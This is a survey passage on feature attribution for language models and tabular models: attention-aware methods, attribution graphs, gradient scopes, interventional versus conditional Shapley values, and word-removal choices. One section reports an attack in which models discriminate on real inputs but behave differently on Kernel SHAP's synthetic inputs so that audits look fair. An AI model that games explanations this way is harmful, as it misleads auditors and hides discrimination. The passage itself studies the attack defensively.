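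Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, split the final hidden state of text-generating models into one part per input token. To score a token, they subtracted its part and recomputed the probability of the next word. Unlike leave-one-out, this needs only one run of the model to score every token. By this measure, the models relied mainly on words that often occur together, and less on grammatical links or expressions that refer to the same thing.

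This subtraction removes what the token contributed through the weights the model used. It differs from leave-one-out, which deletes the token from the prompt and so could also change those weights.

### A token that only directs attention

A small model shows how much this difference can matter. The prompt has three tokens: "7", "4" and an instruction, which is either "first" or "second". A head at the third position copies one of the two numbers to the output. The instruction has a value vector of zero and gets no weight from the head. When the instruction is "first", its query scores 10 with position 1 and 0 with position 2. This gives attention weights of 0.99995 and 0.00005, so the output is almost exactly 7.

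If we hold the attention weights fixed, the token "7" gets a score of 7, while "4" and "first" get almost nothing. These scores add up to the output, so they satisfy completeness, but they miss the effect of "first", even though changing it to "second" lowers the output to 4.

| How to credit "first" | Score |
|---|---|
| Vectors, with attention weights fixed | 0 |
| Gradient through the attention weights, times the score of 10 | 0.001 |
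| Fall in output if a neutral token splits attention evenly | 1.5 |
| Fall in output if "second" replaces it | 3 |

Mohebbi and colleagues argue for keeping the attention weights fixed because changing a token's vector would also change the queries and keys, and the new attention pattern would no longer describe the original text. This makes sense if we want to know what each position contributed under the original attention weights. But if we want to know which words in the prompt determined the answer, the change in attention is part of the effect we want to measure.

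### Sending credit through queries and keys

One remedy is to pass some of the credit back through the softmax. Layer-wise relevance propagation uses rules to pass credit backward, so it needs a rule for this step. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024) approximates the softmax with a first-order Taylor expansion. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh et al., 2026) adopts this approximation in a method called LTP. LTP starts from the direction in the last hidden state that raises the chosen token's logit and carries it backward through the model. At every head, it divides the credit among the query, key and value paths.

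How much credit the queries and keys can receive depends on the quantity

$$\delta_{ij} = a_{ij}\,(u_j - \bar u_i)\cdot\lambda .$$

Here $\bar u_i$ is the weighted average of the value vectors that the head retrieves for position $i$, and $\lambda$ is the direction that matters for the output. The term is large when position $j$ has a sizeable weight and its value differs from the average. In the model above, the head puts nearly all its weight on the 7, so the average is nearly 7 and the difference is 0.00014. The instruction still gets almost no credit, which is the problem Elhage and colleagues noted for gradients. The remedy therefore works best for heads that spread their attention over several positions. The approximation also loses completeness, as Jantsch and colleagues acknowledge.

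The experiments tested LTP on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using factual prompts (Known 1000), questions about a paragraph (SQuAD) and film reviews (IMDb). One measurement zeroed the embeddings of the highest-scoring tokens, and another zeroed the embeddings of all other tokens. The table gives the difference in the correct token's average probability between the two cases, in percentage points, where higher is better.

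| Method | Known 1000 | SQuAD | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8.56 | 1.75 | 1.49 |
| Attention rollout | 2.46 | 28.85 | 7.14 |
| Integrated gradients | 14.57 | 61.61 | 11.12 |
| DePass (vectors, attention fixed) | 16.28 | 59.16 | −15.84 |
| Attention, last layer | 19.57 | 60.08 | 11.89 |
| Attention, average of layers | 19.21 | 72.40 | 11.53 |
| LTP | 28.09 | 74.78 | 30.17 |

DePass, a 2025 method that decomposes hidden states with the rest of the network frozen, did worse than both simple attention scores on all three datasets and worse than chance on IMDb. The large advantage of vector methods on BERT therefore did not carry over to this method on a newer decoder. The comparison does not include DecompX, which Modarressi and colleagues tested only on BERT and RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. LTP had the best overall score on each dataset, which fits the idea that queries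 and keys matter, although it also divides credit within the feed-forward step in its own way.

### The same limit in Anthropic's attribution graphs

Anthropic's attribution graphs follow vectors in more detail, but they also hold attention fixed. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced a model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the layers' outputs from a small number of active features. Many of these features correspond to a recognisable concept. Each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can add to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones.

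With the transcoder fully substituted into an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for half of the test prompts. To study a single prompt, the researchers therefore add the remaining error back at each position and layer, so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They also freeze the attention weights and normalisation divisors, which makes the input to each feature a sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms. These contributions are the edges of a graph. Matching the output exactly doesn't guarantee that the replacement works the same way as the original model, so the researchers also change features in the original and check whether the effects agree with the graph.

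Ameisen and colleagues give an example with a token much like the instruction "first". Given "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph shows paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but "National" has almost no influence. They suspect that "National" mainly affects where the model attends, which their method does not explain. An analyst who read the graph as a list of relevant words could wrongly conclude that "National" does not matter.

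A follow-up addressed this gap. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, wrote that for many prompts the missing information made the original graphs useless. Their solution works on the scores that enter the softmax. Each score is the product of a query and a key, and both depend linearly on hidden states. If $h_i$ is a sum of features $f$ and $h_j$ is a sum of features $g$, then

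$$q_i \cdot k_j = \sum_f \sum_g (f\,W_Q)\cdot(g\,W_K),$$

where each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Biases and the part of the hidden state that the features fail to capture add further terms of the same kind. The method also records how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph, so that an analyst can look up why the important heads attended where they did.

One prompt is a multiple-choice question about when World War II ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The original graph contained a strong edge from the token "B" to the answer "B", which shows what the model copied but not why it chose that option. The new method showed that the relevant heads respond to a "correct answer" feature at the tokens of option B.

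In another prompt, the model has to complete "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The heads that retrieve "Sally" respond to features for the name of an aunt or uncle. Kamath and colleagues removed this feature from the keys at "Sally" in the most important heads, about 3–10% of all heads. The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. When they froze the attention of all other heads, they got the same effect with fewer than half as many heads, probably because later heads would otherwise compensate.

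The method explains attention scores better than attention weights, because a weight also depends on the scores of all competing positions, which researchers still have to inspect by hand. The method also replaces transcoders with features that describe hidden states, so attributions through the feed-forward layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being analysed.

The results don't translate directly into token scores either. In the model with "first" and "second", the score of 10 belongs jointly to the instruction on the query side and position 1 on the key side. An analyst who wants one number per token has to divide the score between them, and the formula doesn't determine how. Two 2026 papers, *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* and *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, also look for the components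 of queries and keys that cause attention. According to the second, tools for explaining why a model attends to a token are still lacking.

### Gradients and curvature

HETA and Jacobian Scopes, both from 2026, let the effects of a token pass through the attention weights instead of holding them fixed. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* computes the score of token $i$ for a chosen next token as

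$$G_i\,\bigl(\tfrac12 S_i + \tfrac12 D_i\bigr).$$

$D_i$ is a form of leave-one-out that measures how much the predicted distribution changes when the method masks token $i$. $S_i$ estimates the curvature of the chosen token's log-probability, which is how quickly the gradient changes as the embedding of token $i$ moves. $G_i$ is token $i$'s share of an attention rollout that also accounts for the length of the value vectors.

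The paper adds the curvature term because gradients fail in flat regions, but where a function is completely flat, as in the first section's example, the curvature is zero too. Curvature helps at a turning point, such as the bottom of $x^2$, where the gradient is 0 but the second derivative is 2. Multiplying by $G_i$ can also remove a token's effect from the score. In the model with "first" and "second", the instruction has a value vector of zero, so $G_i$ is 0 and the score misses the effect that $D_i$ would detect.

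Tests of HETA on GPT-J-6B, Phi-3-Medium, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-3B compared it with nine other methods, including integrated gradients, attention rollout and ReAgent, but not with ALTI, DecompX or AttnLRP. In a test that perturbs the input according to the token scores, HETA reached 10.3 for GPT-J on one dataset, and the best of the other methods reached 2.05.

A second test joined a story to a science passage that answered a question. Its score was the credit on the relevant words in the science passage minus the credit on the story. All scores for a text sum to 1, so by the paper's definition this difference can't exceed 1. But the paper reports 5.10 for HETA on Llama and 3.78 for ReAgent, so these figures can't be the quantity it defines. In one place it also calls the labels for the relevant words human annotations, although GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced them. This test therefore offers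 little support for HETA's claimed lead.

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use only first derivatives of the model. If $y$ is the last hidden state from which the model predicts the next token, and $J_t$ is the matrix of its derivatives with respect to the embedding of token $t$, the token's influence is

$$\lVert v^{\top} J_t \rVert_2 .$$

The vector $v$ selects what to explain, and the paper proposes three choices:

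- Semantic Scope uses the direction that raises the logit of a chosen token. The result is the length of that logit's gradient.
- Fisher Scope uses the direction in which a small change to $y$ alters the whole predicted distribution most.
- Temperature Scope uses the direction of $y$ itself. A longer $y$ with the same direction makes the distribution more sharply peaked, so this score shows which tokens affect the model's confidence.

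Each of the three gradient methods takes one backward pass, which took 0.027 seconds in one example, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. Their scores are unsigned and, like other gradients, can miss a token that only directs attention.

Liu and colleagues tested two sizes each of Llama 3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. The data were English passages whose last word depends on distant context (LAMBADA) and translations from German to English. They set the embeddings of the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens to zero and measured the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. The baselines were random scores, integrated gradients and gradient × input.

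In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best Scope did significantly better than the best baseline. Integrated gradients did better for Gemma 3 4B on translation, and one comparison was inconclusive. Many of the differences are small. For Llama 3.2 1B on LAMBADA, for example, the combined score was 1.32 for Fisher Scope, 1.28 for gradient × input and 0.26 for random scores. Choosing the best method after seeing the results also favours the Scopes slightly, since there are three of them and only two serious baselines.

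Fisher and Temperature Scope often did better than methods that explain the correct token's logit, although neither uses a chosen token. Liu and colleagues suggest that the likely next words depend on the same input tokens that move the whole distribution. Such scores are useful when many continuations would be acceptable, as in translation, but they can't answer contrastive questions, such as why the model predicted one word rather than another.

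## Interventional or conditional: what should stand in for a missing input?

A Shapley value depends on what the model receives in place of the missing inputs. The two main approaches, interventional and conditional, can assign credit to different inputs for the same prediction. Interventional values use replacements drawn without regard to the kept inputs, and they describe what the model does with its inputs. Conditional values use replacements that are likely given the kept inputs, and they describe how informative each input is about the output. Most of the debate concerns tabular data, such as loan applications, where each input is a column, or feature. The arguments also apply to tokens, because the words in a prompt depend on one another too.

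### The two value functions

Let $x$ be the input we want to explain, $S$ the set of kept inputs and $\bar S$ the rest. $X$ is a random input from the data. The two value functions are

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr] - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

Subtracting the average output makes $v(\emptyset) = 0$, as the Shapley formula requires. The scores of either kind therefore add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output.

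*Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024) illustrates the difference with a small data table. For the interventional version, we overwrite the kept columns in every row with the values from $x$, run the model and average the outputs. For the conditional version, we use only the rows that already have those values.

The interventional version measures how the average output changes when we set some inputs to particular values and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. The conditional version gives the output we should expect once we learn that those inputs have those values. The two results agree when the inputs are independent, but usually differ when they are not.

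### Credit for an input that the function never reads

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the interventional and conditional approaches on the function $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$. The two inputs are always equal, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so the credits for the two inputs must sum to 1/2. The table shows the expected output before subtracting the average.

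| Kept inputs | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The columns differ only when we keep only $x_2$. If we set $x_2$ to 1 and draw $x_1$ independently, $x_1$ is 0 half the time. If we instead learn that $x_2$ is 1, we know that $x_1$ is also 1.

Under the interventional version, $x_1$ adds 1/2 in either order and $x_2$ adds nothing, so the Shapley values are 1/2 and 0. Under the conditional version, whichever input comes first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/4, and half of the credit goes to $x_2$, which the function doesn't use.

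Shapley's dummy axiom still holds here because it applies to $v$, not $f$, and the second input raises the conditional $v$ when it is added first. Janzing and colleagues reply that people who use these scores want to know whether $f$ depends on an input, and the axiom no longer guarantees that the scores show this.

The inputs don't have to be identical for this to happen. Rozenfeld gives the conditional values for a linear model $f = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ whose inputs have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$:

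$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2).$$

If the model ignores the first input, so that $\beta_1 = 0$, the score is still $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$. With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\beta_2 = x_1 = 1$, that is 0.4.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the same effect in health data on 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional value was zero. When they included it in the conditional calculation, it received credit and the other features became relatively less important.

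### The causal argument for interventional values

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the program. An applicant's income may affect where they live, but the program's output depends only on the entered numbers, and we could enter a different postcode without changing the income. The causal question about the program is therefore how its output changes when we set some of these numbers.

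Causal theory writes $do(X_S = x_S)$ for setting variables from outside, as opposed to observing their values. If $Y$ is the program's output, then

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

which is the interventional value function before subtracting the average. We don't need to know which features cause which in the world, only that the inputs cause the output.

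Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional expectation, but their general-purpose algorithm, Kernel SHAP, ignored the dependence between kept and missing inputs because the conditional version was hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider this shortcut correct and regard later efforts to approximate the conditional version more closely as a mistake.

Rozenfeld goes further and calls conditional values unsound. For two inputs, they equal the average of two causal calculations, one in which the first input causes the second and one in which the second causes the first. On this reading, conditional values treat correlation as causation in both directions. The objection holds if we interpret the scores as effects, but it has less force if we interpret them as information, because learning that $x_2$ is 1 in the example tells us the output.

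### The case for conditional values

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, start from the idea that $v(S)$ should be our best guess of the output when we know only the inputs in $S$. The conditional expectation is the guess with the smallest expected squared error. They warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. But they measure accuracy against the conditional values, so their comparisons can't show that those values are the right target.

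*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) makes a stronger argument. Interventional values require running the model on combinations of inputs that never occur. For an image of a handwritten digit, the calculation combines some of its pixels with pixels from other digits. For a table with age and driving licence, it may create a licence holder under the legal driving age, as Rozenfeld notes. Training places little or no constraint on what the model does with such inputs, but its outputs for them still enter the average.

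The example of two equal inputs shows how much this can matter. Consider the models

$$g(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + c\,(x_1 - x_2).$$

The second term is 0 whenever the inputs are equal, so the choice of $c$ doesn't change the prediction for any input that occurs. At (1, 1), the interventional values are $1/2 + c/2$ and $-c/2$.

| Model | Interventional values | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (where $c = 0$) | 1/2 and 0 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
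| $x_2$ (where $c = -1$) | 0 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |
| $11x_1 - 10x_2$ (where $c = 10$) | 5.5 and −5 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

No test on real data could distinguish the three models. Their conditional values are identical because the calculation never leaves the real data.

Frye and colleagues also ran an experiment where they knew the correct explanation. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all features were noisy readings of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. The other 1% were outliers, whose first five features clustered around the opposite value. The researchers trained outlier detectors that made no errors and checked whether those five features received the five highest scores. Interventional values failed this check for about a quarter of the outliers with little noise and two-thirds with the most. Conditional values failed far less often.

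The interventional calculation failed because mixing features from different points creates new outliers. The detector responds to these outliers, so its output is already unusual when the five decisive features are missing. This is a serious problem for interventional values even if we only want to explain the detector, because the way they rank features often doesn't reflect why it flagged a point.

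Conditional values also have a clear meaning when the model's predictions equal the true probabilities, because the expected output given $S$ is then $p(y \mid x_S)$, the probability of the outcome given the features in $S$ alone. Frye and colleagues tested this on survey data, predicting LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate model on each of the 1,024 subsets of features and calculated how much accuracy each feature added on average. The results agreed with the conditional values of a single model trained on all ten.

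### Hiding what a model relies on

A developer can manipulate attribution scores by choosing how a model behaves on unnatural inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack by Slack and colleagues (2020). The attackers built models that discriminated on a protected attribute when given realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that Kernel SHAP generates. The resulting scores made the models look fair.

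Frye and colleagues hid a dependence in a different way. They trained a neural network on census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of the data. The interventional value for sex was zero in the second version, but the conditional values were similar in both versions.

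In the attack by Slack and colleagues, the model uses the protected attribute for every real person, so a low score is misleading even as a description of the program. In the census case, a score of zero may correctly indicate that the program doesn't read the entry for sex, but it would be wrong to conclude that the model can't make much the same distinctions using other features.

An auditor looking for indirect discrimination needs to know which features stand in for a protected attribute such as race. In redlining, for example, a lender uses neighbourhood as a substitute for race. Conditional values can reveal this connection, but they don't prove that the model uses it, since any feature correlated with a useful one may receive credit. Chen and colleagues add that ordinary correlation analysis can also find these substitutes.

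### Why conditional values are hard to compute and compare

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows that estimating conditional values directly from a table can give every input the same score, no matter what the model computes. Suppose no other row shares any value with the row we want to explain. Once we keep one input, only that row matches, so the estimate jumps to the final output and the first input we keep gets all the credit. Averaging over all orders then gives every input an equal share.

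In a test using data on 442 patients, a linear model of diabetes progression ignored seven of the ten features, yet those seven still received conditional credit. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made all ten scores identical. Treating nearby values as equal reduces the problem, but the scores then depend on how close two values must be to count as equal.

Better estimates need a second model of how the inputs depend on each other, which adds another source of error, and the analyst must still decide which columns to include. Kumar and colleagues prove that a redundant column can change the conditional values of all the others. For example, if $f = x_Ax_B$ and the inputs are independent fair coin flips with values 0 and 1, each input gets 3/8 at (1, 1). If we add a column C that always equals B and that the model ignores, A's value rises to 5/12, B's falls to 1/6, and C gets 1/6.

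| Columns scored | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3/8 | 3/8 | not scored |
| A, B and C, conditional | 5/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| A, B and C, interventional | 3/8 | 3/8 | 0 |

The predictions stay the same, but under the conditional version A gains credit from the duplicate, while B and C together get less than B had alone. Two audits of one model could therefore give different results because one included an extra column.

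The same problem explains another of Sundararajan and Najmi's criticisms, that conditional values are not additive. In their example, $y$ gets 22.5 for the function $y^2$ and 0 for the function $x$, but 13.25 for their sum. The mismatch arises because they score each separate function only on the input it uses, but score the sum on both inputs. If both inputs are included every time, $y$ gets 11.25 for $y^2$ and 2 for $x$, which add up to 13.25.

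### Choices within the interventional approach

Sundararajan and Najmi mainly want to show that Shapley's uniqueness theorem does not single out one way of explaining a model. Their preferred version, Baseline Shapley, replaces missing inputs with values from a single reference input. They prove that only this method satisfies a longer list of axioms about $f$ itself, including one that gives zero credit to any input $f$ does not use. Averaging its scores over references drawn from the data gives the interventional values defined above.

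A single reference can be useful. For example, an analyst explaining a refused loan can choose a reference with the same age as the applicant, so that all the credit goes to things the applicant could change. In other cases, no reference is an obvious choice.

When we draw references from the data, we can take all the missing inputs from the same row or take each from a different row. Sundararajan and Najmi illustrate the difference with $f = x_1x_2$ and two inputs that are always equal. The average output is 1/2 if we draw both inputs from one row and 1/4 if we draw them separately, so the scores at (1, 1) add up to 1/2 in the first case and 3/4 in the second.

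### Loans and leukaemia

Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between the interventional and conditional versions depends on whether the explanation is meant to be true to the model or true to the data. They tested one application of each kind.

One experiment used a logistic regression model trained to predict loan defaults on data from the lending site LendingClub. The researchers ranked each applicant's features by interventional and by conditional Shapley values, then set up to ten features to their average values, starting with the highest-ranked. The predicted risk of default fell much more when they followed the interventional ranking. Conditional values can rank a feature highly even if the model does not use it, and changing such a feature has no effect on the prediction.

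The test was almost certain to turn out this way, because for a linear model, the interventional value of feature $i$ is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average. The model's score falls by exactly this amount when we set the feature to its average. The experiment therefore shows that interventional values suit this particular question, but not that applicants could change one feature in real life without changing others.

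The second application used measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The researchers chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those genes' activity plus noise. They trained a lasso model, a type of linear regression that tends to select one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values, because they spread credit to correlated genes that the model had dropped.

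Interventional values gave similar results with an elastic net, a related model that itself spreads weight over correlated features. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop. So even when the goal is to learn about the data, conditional values may not be the most practical option. Chen and colleagues conclude that being true to the model is best for most applications of explainable AI.

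### When inputs cause one another

Interventional values give a feature no credit for effects that pass through other features. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, object to this when the causes in the world matter. They use the value function

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr],$$

but they apply the intervention to the real features instead of the numbers entered into the program. Setting one feature can then change others that it causes.

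Their example is a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature alone, although season affects temperature. Suppose the model predicts 100 more rentals for each degree above the annual average of 11 °C, so on a 13 °C day it predicts 200 more than average. Suppose also that the usual temperature is 3 °C in winter and 15 °C in autumn.

| Values for a day with 13 °C | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
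| Interventional, winter or autumn | 0 | 200 |
| Causal, winter | −400 | 600 |
| Causal, autumn | 200 | 0 |

The causal values reflect that 13 °C is unusually warm for winter. If season comes first, it lowers the prediction by 800 and temperature then raises it by 1,000. If temperature comes first, it adds 200 and season adds nothing. The table gives the average of the two orders. Heskes and colleagues also discuss using only orders in which causes come before their effects, which would give season the full −800.

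Conditional values are the same as causal values here, because season causes temperature. If a model instead predicts hotel bookings from season alone, temperature still gets conditional credit because it is evidence of the season, but its causal value is zero because changing the temperature would not change the season. If a model's inputs include links of both kinds, causal values can differ from both interventional and conditional ones. To calculate causal values, the analyst needs at least partial knowledge of what causes what.

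### Leaving out unrealistic combinations

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a compromise, ManifoldShap. Two of them had defended interventional values with Janzing in 2019. Their method keeps the intervention but averages only over a region $\mathcal{Z}$ of realistic inputs:

$$v(S) = \frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X)\,\mathbf{1}(X \in \mathcal{Z}) \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr]}{P\bigl(X \in \mathcal{Z} \mid do(X_S = x_S)\bigr)}.$$

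The indicator $\mathbf{1}(X \in \mathcal{Z})$ is 1 for realistic inputs and 0 for all others. In the simplest case, we draw missing inputs as we would for interventional values, discard the unrealistic combinations, and average the outputs for the rest.

In one experiment, two inputs had a correlation of 0.85 and the correct output was equal to the first, so ideally the second should never receive more credit. The researchers then changed the model's behaviour outside a region that held about 99.9% of the data's probability, which did not affect its test error. The table shows how often each method gave the second input more credit than the first across 500 data points.

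| Values | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | more than 50% |
| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

Conditional values made this error for more than 30% of the points even with the original model.

Taufiq and colleagues also adapted the attack by Slack and colleagues to records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida. The model relied only on race for realistic inputs and on two irrelevant columns for unrealistic ones. The researchers made those columns correlate with race. Interventional and conditional values ranked an irrelevant column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most defendants and never ranked an irrelevant column first.

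These results probably overstate how well the method works, because it used the same boundary between realistic and unrealistic inputs as the altered model. An outside auditor would have to estimate that boundary without knowing where the model's behaviour changes.

Taufiq and colleagues acknowledge a trade-off in the choice of $\mathcal{Z}$. A larger region brings the scores closer to interventional values and reflects the program's causal structure more accurately, but it leaves more room for manipulation. When the inputs are very strongly dependent, the restricted scores may be the same as the conditional ones. In the example with two equal inputs, only (0, 0) and (1, 1) are realistic, so keeping $x_2 = 1$ forces $x_1$ to be 1, and both methods give each input a score of 1/4.

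### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the interventional and conditional versions a catch-22. They also raise objections that apply even when all inputs are independent. If a model multiplies two independent inputs with mean 0, then at (100, 0.01) the output is 1 and each input gets a score of 1/2. The scores are the same at (1, 1), so they don't reflect the difference in size between 100 and 0.01.

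Scores can also mislead someone who wants to change an outcome. For $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$ and a normally distributed input with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0. At $x = 1$ the output reaches its maximum of 2, so the input's score is +2. Increasing $x$ from there would lower the output, though the positive score may suggest the opposite.

The comparison with an average output may be unnatural. In the first example of this section, the average is 1/2, which the function never returns. Kumar and colleagues conclude that Shapley values are unsuitable as a general solution. Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions is not a fatal flaw, since each has its uses. They address the catch-22 but not the other objections.

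### Explaining the program or the prediction problem

The models $x_1$ and $x_2$ in the earlier table illustrate the disagreement. These two programs solve the same prediction problem, but one reads the first input and the other reads the second. Their scores should differ if we want to explain the program, but should be the same if we want to explain how the inputs relate to the predictions on real data.

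Experiments can't settle the choice between interventional and conditional replacement, because we have to decide what to explain before we can say which scores are correct. *Null importance* (2026) points out that even a score of zero means different things under different value functions.

The question of which tokens in a prompt caused an answer is about the model's computation. If the model uses "Francisco" but does not use "San", then "San" should get zero credit, however often the two words occur together. Interventional values are therefore the natural choice, although the objection that they rely on unnatural inputs applies to prompts too.

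### Current practice

Interventional Shapley values are now the most common version, according to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026). *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that they are the default in recent releases of TreeSHAP, a fast algorithm for decision-tree models. The software package shapr offers many ways to estimate conditional values.

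TreeSHAP has a second option that estimates conditional expectations from how the training data pass through the trees. But Aas and colleagues found that these estimates could be highly inaccurate when features depended on each other, and Frye and colleagues found that the option's results roughly followed the interventional ones.

Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional values for debugging and for studying a model's mechanism, and conditional values for measuring predictive importance in the observed data. They also ask researchers to state which version they used, since "SHAP values" alone could mean either.

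The choice may matter less to the people who read the scores. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight versions, including interventional and conditional ones, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. No version made the participants' decisions more accurate than they were without an explanation, but the explanations made participants more confident.

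## How can a word be removed from a prompt?

An analyst can remove a word from a prompt by deleting it or replacing it, and the choice affects the word's score. A replacement chosen without regard to the other words gives an interventional score, and one that fits them gives a conditional score. Both scores can miss redundant words, because when two words imply each other, removing only one changes little. An analyst therefore also has to remove words together or score whole phrases and sentences.

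### Five ways to remove a word

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) uses the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" from a film review. The table shows five ways to remove "never" before a model classifies the sentence as positive or negative.

| Operation | What the model receives | Grammar and meaning | Positions of the other words | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Her acting fails to impress | Correct here, with the opposite meaning | Later words move up by one | Interventional |
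| Mask or padding token | Her acting (mask) fails to impress | A gap, if the model has learned to treat the token as one | Unchanged | Interventional |
| Zero vector | No equivalent in words | No word at this position | Unchanged | Interventional |
| Random word | Her acting Tuesday fails to impress | Usually broken, with an unrelated meaning added | Unchanged if the token count stays the same | Interventional |
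| Likely substitute | Her acting often fails to impress | Usually intact, with the substitute's meaning | Unchanged if the token count stays the same | Conditional |

The first three operations compare the prompt with a single reference, as Baseline Shapley does. When the analyst replaces the word with a random word or a likely substitute, they should try many replacements and average the outputs, because any single replacement could give an unusual output.

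Each operation can have side effects. Deleting "fails" from "Her acting never fails to impress" leaves "Her acting never to impress", so the output may change partly because the sentence is ungrammatical. Replacing a word's embedding with a zero vector doesn't remove its position from the attention calculation. In a model without bias terms, the position's key in the first layer is also zero, so its match score with every query is 0. The softmax turns that score into a positive weight, which takes attention away from the other positions. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) also tests changing the attention mask so that other positions can't draw on the word.

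### Placeholders that the model has not learned

Hase and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong with a mask token. Suppose we train BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then explain its judgements by replacing each word with the mask token. Each score compares the model's output for a word with its output for the mask token. The training data never contained that token, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as the random initial weights. The scores therefore depend partly on those accidents, although readers expect them to show what the model learned about each word.

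One remedy is to train the model on additional copies of its inputs with most of the tokens removed. This lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points on average across six datasets. It helps developers who plan for it, but retraining a finished model changes it, so an analyst who does this is no longer explaining the original model.

Some models learn a placeholder for a missing word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens at every position, so its mask token serves this purpose. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) replaces "green" in "He is a green hand" with a mask token and claims that this removes the word's meaning without making the input unnatural. That is plausible only for a model trained with such a token.

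*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (2026) reduces the distortion from placeholders by training a linear layer on the outputs of the unchanged model. This also works for models available only through an API, but the scores then describe the model together with the added layer.

The choice of placeholder can also change which attribution method performs best in a comparison. When Liu and colleagues repeated theirs with padding tokens instead of zero vectors, one of their Jacobian Scopes came first or tied for first in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, including the one that integrated gradients had won with zero vectors. They avoided tokens that mark the start or end of a text, because these can attract a lot of attention. The exception was Qwen, which uses the same token for padding and the end of a text.

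### Substitutes from a language model

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, replaced each word with every likely alternative. If $x_{-i}$ is the text without word $i$, the classifier's probability for class $y$ becomes

$$p(y \mid x_{-i}) = \sum_w p(y \mid w, x_{-i})\,p(w \mid x_{-i}).$$

The sum runs over the vocabulary, and its second factor is BERT's probability for word $w$ in the gap. This weighted average is the conditional value function for one missing word. The score is the difference between the log-odds of the class with the original word and the log-odds computed from the average.

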